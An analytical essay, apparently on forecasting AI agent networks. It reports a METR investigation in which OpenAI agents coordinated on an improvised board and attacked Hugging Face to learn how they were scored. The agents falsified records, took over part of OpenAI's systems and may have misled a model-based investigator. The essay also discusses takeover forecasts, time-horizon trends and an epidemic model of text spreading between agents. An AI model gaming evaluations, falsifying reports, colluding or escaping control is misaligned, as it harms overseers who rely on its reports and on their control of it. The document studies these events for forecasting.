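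About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started it, but with a much larger computing budget. The first agent handed over its notes, and the new agent went on to send hundreds of assignments to others. It never controlled the whole board, and other agents led the attack. METR estimates that the new agent sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July. However, the agents it instructed also passed work on, and 9 of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received a task that originated with it.

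The handover also shows how a project can outlast the agents working on it. In another example, after an agent mistakenly posted under another's name, some agents began signing messages cryptographically on 13 July so that others could check who had written them. A later group of agents found the board and adopted the practice, although most of the earlier agents had stopped.

METR judges the network reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. But the agents did not find a general way to deceive the scoring program during the period METR studied, and METR could not tell how much of their coordination helped them and how much distracted them.

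### How reliable the accounts are

The investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long. They read only a small part themselves and relied heavily on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was describing, made errors that the investigators did not notice right away, and may have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was. The investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

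These problems affect some findings more than others. The message count comes from a copy of the board, which the investigators sorted with simple text patterns. To check for missing transcripts, they tried to find which agents wrote 100 random messages and succeeded for 99, although this search also relied on a model. The figure of 700 attackers depends on the model's judgement, as do most claims about motives. About 7% of the transcripts also contain entries that agents falsified, though all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

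OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited how many passages of the agents' reasoning the investigators could quote. METR also says it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators when it made some of its editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

Commentators also disagree about how to describe these events. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote that three "civilizations" of AIs rose and fell. In his account, the first ended with the breakdown on 4 July, the second attacked Hugging Face, and the third took over part of OpenAI's computer systems between 13 and 19 July. Critics objected that programs have neither civilizations nor desires. Patel replied that nobody can make sense of this behaviour without words such as "intention" and "collaboration".

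For a forecaster, the main problem with "civilization" is that it suggests a single kind of continuity, when there were two. OpenAI had erased the first board before the second began, so the later agents could not read its messages. They were connected to the earlier period through training, because OpenAI had trained their model while the first board existed. The agents that arrived after 13 July could read what their predecessors had written. Erasing a board breaks the link through messages but not the link through training.

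The word "sacrifice" can also mislead. Agents used it when they agreed to risky experiments, but many already believed they had lost their chance of passing, so they had little to give up. Patel responds that some clearly thought they were giving something up, and cites an agent that wrote of a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget. But that agent also reasoned that an earlier mistake had made its own run less valuable, and METR did not confirm that it carried out the experiment.

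Many posts on OpenAI's board pass Scott Alexander's test of having real causes and real effects. He had found little on Moltbook that did. Agents on OpenAI's board carried out work that others had assigned and reproduced findings that others had posted. METR had a model rate messages by how much they changed what their readers did next, and found that a small share of messages accounted for much of the effect.

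### What Cotra had expected

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, later listed the mistaken assumptions she had held before the investigation. She knew several models were involved, but assumed either that a few agents had broken out separately, that one agent had started several helpers, or that the test was designed for groups. She had read that agents left each other notes, but suspected this was a garbled account of something ordinary, such as the summaries an agent writes for itself when its record gets too long. She also thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks.

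Instead she found about 1,200 agents on separate runs that had organised large projects together. They already had the answers and mostly wanted to know how the scoring worked. She was also surprised by how readily they helped each other, even though this somewhat hindered their own tasks, and by how much effort they put into falsifying their records.

Cotra's expectations were reasonable given the publicly known cases, which typically involved one agent cheating on one task. But OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had been creating improvised message boards since at least May. Part of her surprise therefore came from lacking information that OpenAI had not made public, and that part doesn't show that the behaviour was unforeseeable.

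She then wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt like more than half of the way to a full AI takeover that begins with agents gaining control of an AI company. She expected that agents would probably be able to set up a hidden and lasting operation inside such a company within six months, and was not sure that another clear warning would come first. Patel, by contrast, expects more warnings, but thinks this may be the last one he can understand.

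Cotra's forecast extrapolates a trend from very few cases. No one has a way to measure the distance to an AI takeover, so no one can check whether the agents have covered half of it. The incident was far more severe than any publicly documented before it, and the most extreme case is a poor guide to a trend if incidents vary widely. Her six-month claim is easier to assess because it specifies an ability and a date, around the end of February 2027. But if no hidden operation comes to light by then, agents may still have been able to set one up.

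### Posts on a disused wiki

Agents that appear to have been OpenAI's also used a public website as shared memory. Outside researchers found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on a German-language wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents used more than 3,700 names.

The agents found the wiki useful because of how their tasks were set up. Each agent had to look up answers to a series of questions, usually five. It had plenty of time for the first question but sometimes only about a minute for each later one. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so another agent's post could give them an answer they had no time to search for. Agents also tried to find out the later questions in advance.

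The agents began by posting lists of links on 24 May. On 16 June they started writing to each other in large numbers, and they made about 13,000 edits in the next seven days, compared with about 5,000 in the rest of the period. Even if all of those 5,000 came in the first 23 days, the daily rate rose more than eightfold. An observer who extended the trend of the first three weeks would have missed this change, although part of it may reflect OpenAI running more agents.

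People also replied to the posts, and agents answered them. When the wiki's administrator began deleting pages, one agent noticed the order of the deletions and made a backup that was likely to last longer. Visits from OpenAI's office network began on 21 June, and the agents almost stopped posting the next day. The researchers think OpenAI intervened.

They identified the agents by network addresses and the names the agents gave themselves, and had no access to the agents' reasoning. They believe these were not the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But the two cases are not fully independent evidence, because both groups of agents probably came from the same company in the same months and may have had similar training.

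### Why these agents cooperated when Moltbook's barely did

Moltbook's agents hardly replied to each other, even though there were far more of them and their forum was built for conversation. OpenAI's agents had only an improvised board, and several differences could explain why they made much better use of it.

Having a common task probably mattered most. Every agent on the board was working on the same kind of problem and expected the same scoring method, so one agent's finding could help hundreds of others, and they could test whether it worked. A Moltbook agent that read about another agent's day with its owner usually could not use the information. Agents also pooled answers on the wiki, while working on a quite different kind of task, which supports this explanation.

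ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30–40% of the security tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, according to METR, and the agents that looked for other routes usually had one of these tasks. The first note in May also came from an agent that could not complete its task. Impossible tasks therefore help explain why agents started looking for help. They explain less about why agents shared what they found, since the wiki's users shared findings on questions that had answers.

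About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal research model. METR noticed that the agents immediately understood very short messages that seemed to lack context, and suggests that similar models working on similar tasks may share context without stating it. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also joined the board, so a shared model was not essential.

The role of training is harder to assess. Patel says OpenAI was training the research model in May to collaborate with other agents and to keep trying when a task seems impossible. He says training must have strengthened the habit of using the board, because agents that used it would have scored better. OpenAI confirms that the model was in training while the first board existed, which makes Patel's explanation plausible but doesn't show how often using the board earned a higher score. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the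 agents had learnt to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from each other. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

The remaining possible explanation is the rise in general capability between January and July. Moltbook was still shallow in October, even though owners could have moved their agents to newer models by then, which suggests that greater capability was not enough by itself. The comparison is rough, because many owners may not have switched and none had access to OpenAI's research model.

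The agents needed ability as well as a common task. Before June 2025, researchers had deliberately tried to make agents cooperate and got poor results. To benefit from a board, agents must produce findings that work, recognise which posts matter and follow a plan for days. Weaker agents given the same impossible tasks and the same board would probably have filled it with requests that nobody could answer.

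Capability and conditions therefore seem to multiply each other's effects. If so, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the difference each explains. An experiment could test this by giving older and newer models the same tasks, with and without a shared board and training in collaboration. Nobody outside OpenAI can run it on the model that mattered most, which the company deactivated after the incident. Forecasters have a much longer record for capability alone, because researchers have measured the length of tasks that models dating back to 2019 can complete.

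## Task length from 2019 to 2026: forecasting from the current point and from the current slope

METR has estimated the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, covering models released since 2019. The series is long enough to test forecasts from the current point and from the current slope against what happened next. Others have made dated predictions about it, some much too low and some much too high.

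### What the time horizon measures

METR gives agents software tasks that take people from a second to more than 20 hours. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of these tasks and uses their times as a measure of difficulty. For each model, it fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

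METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misreadings of the measure. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The agent's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, because they are self-contained and a program can score them. The human times come from people new to the problem, who are slower than an employee who knows the code.

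METR (2026) published revised estimates in January, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The estimated horizon is 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 (March 2023), 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), and 320 minutes for its Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025).

On an ordinary chart of these values, the early models would all lie along the bottom. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling takes up the same distance and steady doubling is a straight line. Extending a straight line gives a different forecast on each scale. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew by about 2.5 minutes a month. Another nine months at that rate gives 82 minutes, while continued doubling gives far more. METR found that steady doubling fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than steady addition did.

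### One formula for both forecasts

In 1985, the forecasting researchers Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie published a method called the damped trend, which treats the current point and the current slope as two ends of a range. The forecast for *h* periods ahead is

forecast = level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^*h*) × slope.

The level is the current value, and the slope is the current change per period. φ (phi) is a number, normally between 0 and 1, that sets how much of the slope carries over from each period to the next. If φ is 0, the bracket is 0 and the forecast stays at the current level, and if φ is 1, the bracket equals *h* and the forecast follows the current slope. If φ is 0.9, the forecast grows by 90% of the slope in the first period, 81% in the second and about 73% in the third.

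Damped trends have done well in forecasting competitions. The organisers hold back the latest part of thousands of data series, mostly from business and economics, and see which method predicts it most accurately. In the M3 competition, which had 3,003 series, Makridakis and Hibon (2000) found that the damped trend beat both an undamped trend and a forecast that kept the level constant. In the M4 competition of 2018, which had 100,000 series, the average percentage error was about 12.7% for the damped trend, 13.1% for the constant level and 13.8% for the undamped trend. The best entry, which combined a similar method with a neural network, had an error of 11.4%.

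A forecaster who knows nothing else about a series therefore has some reason to choose a φ slightly below 1. But the gaps between the methods are small, and few business series double several times within a few years, so the competitions provide little evidence about series that do.

### Nine months from February 2025

In February 2025 the longest horizon was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes. Suppose a forecaster wanted to predict the longest horizon three quarters later. Since 2019 it had doubled about every seven months (207 days), a slope of 91/207, or 0.44 doublings per 91-day quarter.

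The forecast from the current point is 60 minutes. Continuing the current slope of 0.44 doublings per quarter for three quarters gives 1.32 doublings, or about 150 minutes (60 × 2^1.32). If the slope is damped by a factor of φ = 0.9 each quarter, the total is 0.44 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 1.07 doublings, or about 126 minutes. The measured value for November was 320 minutes.

The forecaster could also have chosen a steeper slope. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first report, in March 2025, noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, although this was based on only six models. The table includes forecasts at those rates.

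| Forecast from February 2025 | Minutes in November 2025 | Measured value (320) divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Current point (φ = 0) | 60 | 5.3 |
| Slope in minutes per month | 82 | 3.9 |
| Damped trend (φ = 0.9) | 126 | 2.5 |
| Doubling every 207 days (φ = 1) | 150 | 2.1 |
| Doubling every 5 months | 209 | 1.5 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 285 | 1.1 |
| Doubling every 3 months | 480 | 0.7 |

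The forecast from the current point did worst, and damping made the slope forecast worse because growth was speeding up. The forecast with the 207-day slope would reach 320 minutes only if φ were about 1.33, meaning that the growth rate rose by a third every quarter. The choice of slope mattered more than the choice between φ = 0.9 and φ = 1.

This test favored the forecast from the current slope. The series tracks the best model so far, so it can't fall, and a forecast from the current point can be right or too low but never too high. The test also covers a single period, chosen after its outcome was known.

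METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which excludes the slope forecast of 150. But with the older set of tasks, the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so someone using the figures available in November 2025 could not have ruled out the slope forecast. METR corrected another mistake in its calculations in March 2026. Even if the correction had cut the Opus 4.5 estimate by a fifth, to 256 minutes, the order of the point, damped and 207-day forecasts would not change.

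Damping has a larger effect over longer periods. With φ at 0.9, the bracket can never exceed 9, so the damped forecast from February 2025 levels off at about 15.5 hours. Within a year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Some series do level off, as epidemics do when too few people are left to infect, but a forecaster who expects this needs a reason to think there is a limit and some idea of where it lies.

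### Which slope to extend

METR's data give three different slopes, depending on where the trend line starts. The horizon doubled every 197 days counting from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. At these rates, the 320-minute horizon of November 2025 would grow to 19, 37 or 93 hours in a year. All three are forecasts from the current slope, so two people using the same method can differ by a factor of almost five.

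Other checks mostly support a doubling time of four to five months in recent years. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to a separate set of machine-learning problems and finds that the time horizon doubled every 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026. However, its figures for how long the tasks take humans are a language model's estimates rather than measurements, and its time horizon for Opus 4.6 is 38 hours, about three times METR's figure.

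Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that, according to Epoch, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's version of the index gives a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with each increase of about five points. The two rates therefore correspond to doublings every 4.3 and 3.7 months. These doubling times don't independently confirm METR's results, because the conversion uses METR's data.

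METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The slope of the trend is more reliable than its level because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope. The study could not test for one bias that would change it, which would arise if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks.

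The other study, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and so cover equal distances on the logarithmic scale. The horizon passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This would explain some rapid growth before 2025, but not the rise from 60 to 320 minutes, which was entirely above that range.

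### Schrittwieser's case for the slope and Ord's for a slowdown

In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, argued for extrapolation in a widely read essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared commentators on AI to people in the first weeks of Covid-19 who looked at the small number of cases and dismissed the growth rate. He argued that models still made obvious mistakes, but METR's trend had continued for years with no sign of slowing. By extending the trend, he predicted that models would reach a task horizon of eight hours by mid-2026. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026.

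His forecast of the number was close but slightly low. He described the result as models that could work autonomously for full working days, which is a larger claim. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's normal work.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, because he thinks the methods behind recent gains will be hard to keep scaling up. Companies have improved their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a reward if it succeeds. When an attempt takes hours, the result provides very little information for the computation used, and the problem grows with the length of the task. Companies could still multiply their spending on reinforcement learning quickly, because it began as a small part of the total. Once it is a large part, another tenfold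 increase means multiplying almost the whole budget by ten. Models also do better when they reason for longer, but the extra reasoning adds to the cost of every use.

*METR Time Horizons* makes a similar argument and forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Ord's argument gives a forecaster a reason to set φ below 1, which a straight trend line can't provide, but it doesn't show when the damping starts.

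The newest evidence, however, suggests that progress has sped up for now. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next year, but had little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. According to the technology writer Ramez Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

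If AI does speed up AI research, progress feeds back on itself and even φ = 1 is too low. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a review of forecasters' reactions to METR's assessment, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly shift the predicted dates. A forecaster who accounts for this feedback should widen the range of dates as well as move it earlier.

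### How earlier forecasts did

Expert panels have tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists' median answer was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

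People who extrapolate trends have also been too cautious. Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI, predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she reports that Opus 4.6 reached half her median within weeks. She then predicted more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, according to AI Productivity, and added that the concept "starts to break down" at that length.

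A forecast of a different kind of horizon failed even faster. *Think Fast* measured how long a task models can do when they must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model solved nearly all the tasks.

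Other forecasts were too high. Early in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought a horizon of eight hours by August was a real possibility, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. If METR's assessment is right, he made the opposite error in 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research that year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

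The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Comparisons with its milestones have put actual progress at about 65 to 75% of the scenario's pace, so 12 months of the scenario would take 16 to 18 months in reality. Mowshowitz argues that METR's finding at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario, so whether progress is ahead of or behind *AI 2027* now depends on which quantity is compared.

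These examples are not a representative sample, since people write more about forecasts that missed badly. Among them, the forecasts that were too low usually assumed that recent growth would slow or return to its long-run rate. Greenblatt's forecast in 2025 was too high because he expected a new training method to produce a sudden jump. Assuming that recent growth continues at the same rate gives a forecast between these two, so it is a sensible starting point even though it rarely hits the exact value.

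### Beyond 16 hours, and outside the test

The METR series became much harder to interpret in 2026. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) explains that the set has only about 230 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. The mix of tasks at a given length can therefore shift a result by a factor of two in either direction. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. The three slopes predicted horizons ranging from 19 to 93 hours for November 2026, but a forecaster using the METR series that month could not tell where in that range the horizon fell.

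METR added longer and more open-ended tasks that month in a new study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the results useful.

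Naam argues that the benchmark is also misleading within its range. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data on work that researchers at OpenAI and Google give to agents. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively. He previously read OpenAI's figures for January to July as flat, and he now describes growth from June to October as dramatically slower than forecast.

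OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents in October thus succeeded more often on the longer tasks than agents in March had on tasks half as long. Some of the gain may come from researchers handing over different tasks. Success still varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

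A rough calculation shows how Naam and OpenAI can both be right. If we fit a curve like METR's to the two success rates for March and another to the two for October, the length of task at which agents succeed half the time rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 10 minutes, doubling about every five months. The length at which they succeed 80% of the time rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are too few for a reliable curve, and the 80% values lie far from both of them. Still, the calculation suggests that agents got much better at sometimes completing long tasks and only slightly better at reliably completing short ones.

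For an agent network, the right success rate to use depends on how the agents share their work. An agent that pays its owner's bills must be reliable, so the 80% curve or a stricter one applies. When agents pool their findings, as OpenAI's did, a single success can be enough. If a hundred agents each have a 5% chance of solving a problem and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Agents running on the same model tend to fail in the same way, so the true figure would be lower.

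### How many agents are running

A forecast about networks also needs the number of agents, for which the data are much poorer. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 of its agents running at once, but a single figure gives only the current point and no slope.

OpenAI's figures come closer to a time series. OpenAI (2026) reported in September that, before June, its research organisation's agents ran for less time in total than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this total includes agents started by other agents. By October the agents ran for 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda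 humana* (2026).

An elevenfold rise in five months is a doubling about every six weeks, far faster than any estimate for the time horizon. But the rate can't last long, because another year of it would multiply the October figure by more than 300. The median researcher's agents already cost $2,400 a day at list prices in October, so they would then cost more than $700,000 a day unless prices fell. Cost is a specific reason to forecast slower growth in this trend, and the time horizon has no equally clear limit.

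The figures also measure different things. Spread evenly over 24 hours, 5.7 agent-workdays would mean about two agents running per researcher at any moment. But two-thirds of researchers ran at least four at once during busy periods, and iXBT reports that more than a tenth ran at least 16. The researcher at the 90th percentile also spent almost ten times as much as the median researcher. A forecaster can't tell from an average whether the company has many small groups of agents or a few very large ones.

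Nobody outside the companies checks these numbers the way METR checks models, and no one publishes a count across companies. Running time also doesn't measure how many of the agents read each other's writing.

### From capability to consequences

If a forecaster in November 2025 had correctly predicted a 12-hour horizon for the following February, the forecast would have helped with some questions about networks. An agent that loses track of its task after an hour can't coordinate a project lasting several days, so the forecast would have given a reason to start taking such projects seriously.

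Extrapolating the trend in task length would not have revealed what agents would do together. METR gives each agent its own task and a clear measure of success, and the result doesn't depend on what other agents write. METR's chart doesn't show the difference between Moltbook and the message board that OpenAI's agents started less than four months later.

Some effects need very little capability. Agents could already pass texts on to each other when their time horizons were a few minutes, and a forecaster has to measure the spread of such texts separately from time horizons.

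## Epidemics and self-spreading text: why early growth does not show the final size

A text can spread between agents much as a disease spreads between people. One agent reads it and stores a copy, other agents find the copy, and some of them store it too. Epidemiologists have studied for nearly a century when such a process dies out and when it reaches a large part of a population. Their simplest model shows why a long run of small outbreaks doesn't rule out a large one, and why nobody can predict an outbreak's final size from its early growth.

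### R and the size of an outbreak

The SIR model sorts people into susceptible, infected and recovered. As *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) explains, susceptible people may catch the disease when they meet someone infected, and infected people recover at a certain rate. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects while nearly everyone else is still susceptible. *Structures of the Basic Reproduction Number R₀ Across Compartmental Disease Models* (2026) breaks it down into the contact rate, the chance of transmission per contact and the time a person stays infectious. For a text that agents copy, this becomes

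R = contacts per day × chance of copying × days carried.

A contact here is another agent reading a carrier's copy. Suppose 20 agents a day read each copy, 1% of them store the text, and a copy lasts three days. Then R is 20 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.6. One seed leads to an average of 0.6 new carriers in the first generation, 0.36 in the second, 0.22 in the third, and so on. The average total, including the seed, is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents, whether the population is a thousand or a million.

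If 2% of readers store the text, R is 1.2 and each generation is 20% larger than the one before. Growth now stops only when many readers have already had the text. Let *z* be the share of agents that ever carry it, and assume that agents which drop it don't take it up again. Each carrier passes the text on 1.2 times on average, counting the times it reaches an agent that has already had it, so the average agent receives it R*z* times. If these copies land at random, a share e^(−R*z*) of agents receive none. They are the agents that escape, so

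*z* = 1 − e^(−R*z*).

For R = 1.2 the solution is *z* = 0.31, or about 47,000 agents in a population of 150,000, which is Karpathy's count for Moltbook. Doubling the chance of copying can therefore turn an outbreak of 2.5 agents into one of 47,000.

Early growth usually doesn't show an outbreak's final size, because chance matters most when there are few carriers. If each carrier passes the text to 1.2 others on average (R = 1.2), any one carrier still has a 30% chance of passing it to nobody. About 69% of outbreaks that start from one carrier die out early, even though R is above the threshold of 1.

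The result also depends on whether an agent that drops the text can pick it up again. An agent whose memory has been wiped can, because it has no immunity. In that case the outbreak needn't end, and the share of agents carrying the text settles at 1 − 1/R, or about 17%.

### How R can pass 1 unnoticed

Persistent memory increases the number of days a text is carried. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reports that on the wiki OpenAI's agents used in June 2026, an agent was typically active for two hours, but a page lasted about 15 days before the moderator deleted it. A note on a page could therefore last 180 times as long as one in an agent's private memory. But R depends on how long a text stays in view, and a page can exist long after agents have stopped finding it. When agents added to an existing page for the first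 time, they chose one from the last 100 lines of the list of recent edits 89% of the time.

A larger forum increases contacts mainly for posts that everyone sees, such as those on the front page, because each agent still reads only a limited number of posts a day.

Agents that act more readily on text are more likely to copy it. More capable agents might store a useful tip more often because they can see what it is good for. They might also be better at ignoring spam, so greater capability could increase R for some texts and reduce it for others.

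Together, these changes can raise R above 1 even if each is small. If contacts, the chance of copying and the days carried each rise by 20%, R goes from 0.6 to 1.04. At that value, a text that takes off reaches about 7% of the 150,000 agents, or about 10,000.

Before the change, an observer would have seen only outbreaks that died out, and would have forecast that such texts don't spread far. The average size of an outbreak does rise as R approaches 1, from 2.5 agents at 0.6 to 5 at 0.8 and 10 at 0.9, which could serve as a warning, but the signal is noisy. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* (Drake, 2005) presents a model in which the standard deviation of outbreak sizes is larger than their mean once R is above about 0.41, even if the forecaster knows every parameter exactly. At R = 0.6 the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 3.9. An observer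 might need to record a hundred outbreaks to be confident that the average had doubled. Measuring the three factors directly would give an earlier warning than counting outbreaks.

### Underestimating growth, and extending it for ever

People tend to underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people growing series, as numbers or graphs, and asked them to continue them. Often two-thirds of the answers were below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth didn't help, and Wagenaar and Timmers found in 1978 that giving people more data points didn't either. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans perceived the growth of Covid-19 as linear, but that telling them to avoid this mistake improved their estimates.

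A forecaster can avoid the bias by plotting the series on a logarithmic scale and extending the straight line, but can then easily overestimate the final size, because the line has no upper limit. Real outbreaks usually follow something closer to a logistic curve, on which growth slows as the total approaches a limit. If the limit is *K* and the current number is *N*, the growth rate is the initial rate multiplied by (1 − *N*/*K*). At 1% of the limit, growth is only 1% slower than on the exponential curve, and few counts are accurate enough to show the difference.

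The table shows three curves that start with 10 carriers and initially double every week.

| Week | Limit of 10,000 | Limit of 100,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 158 | 160 | 160 |
| 6 | 602 | 636 | 640 |
| 8 | 2,040 | 2,496 | 2,560 |
| 10 | 5,062 | 9,290 | 10,240 |
| 15 | 9,704 | 76,620 | 327,680 |

In week four, failing to count two carriers would hide the difference between growth that stops at 10,000 and growth with no limit. Any series still far below its limit has this problem, and the record of AI task lengths may be one of them.

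Even precise data on early growth does not determine the final size, because different values of R can produce the same growth. In the SIR model, the number of carriers initially grows at a daily rate of (R − 1) divided by the average number of days an agent carries the text. A text with R = 1.2 that agents carry for 3 days and a text with R = 2 that agents carry for 15 days both grow by about 7% a day, but the first eventually reaches 31% of the population and the second 80%. To tell them apart early on, an observer would have to know how long agents carry the text.

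### Spain in the spring of 2020

*Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, PNAS, 2020) examines whether forecasters could have predicted the turning point and end of Spain's first wave of Covid-19. It adds a group of confined people to the SIR model. Confined people can't catch the disease, but some leave confinement to do essential work or because they break the rules. In this model, a lockdown stops the growth only if it brings R below 1. A weaker lockdown slows the growth for a while, and then cases rise exponentially again, at a lower rate than before the lockdown. The curve of cases bends in both situations, so a bend doesn't show that the epidemic is under control.

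Spain closed its schools on 11 March and ordered a strict lockdown on 14 March. The model fit the daily figures up to 29 March well, but some parameter values compatible with those figures led to a peak in cases under the existing measures, while others led to continued but slower growth. The estimated chance of a peak was 26%.

Cases peaked around 18 April, but this doesn't show that the 26% was wrong. On 30 March Spain also closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks, which Castro and colleagues think may have contributed substantially. A forecaster who extended the late-March slope would have missed the peak. The bend in the curve wasn't good evidence of success either, although that conclusion turned out to be right.

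The end of the epidemic was hard to predict even after the peak. With data up to 9 May, the model's estimates of when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 spread over about three months, centred on the end of October. Better data would not have been enough, because the possible futures still diverged widely when the researchers fitted the model to only the growing phase of perfect data it had generated. They conclude that forecasters can give probabilities for different outcomes but can make reliable predictions only for a short time ahead.

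In other epidemics, too, analysts could recognise turning points only in retrospect. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* finds that its method could detect three turning points in Toronto's SARS outbreak between 5 and 10 days after they happened. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of the final size settled only when the data ran slightly past the turning point. In South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak, a standard estimate of R fell below 1 about two weeks after transmission had collapsed, according to *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026). That delay is roughly the average time between the onset of symptoms in one patient and in the people that patient infects, which is 12.6 days for MERS. A text can pass between agents in minutes, so both the delay and the time available to respond would be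 much shorter.

### Measurements among real agents

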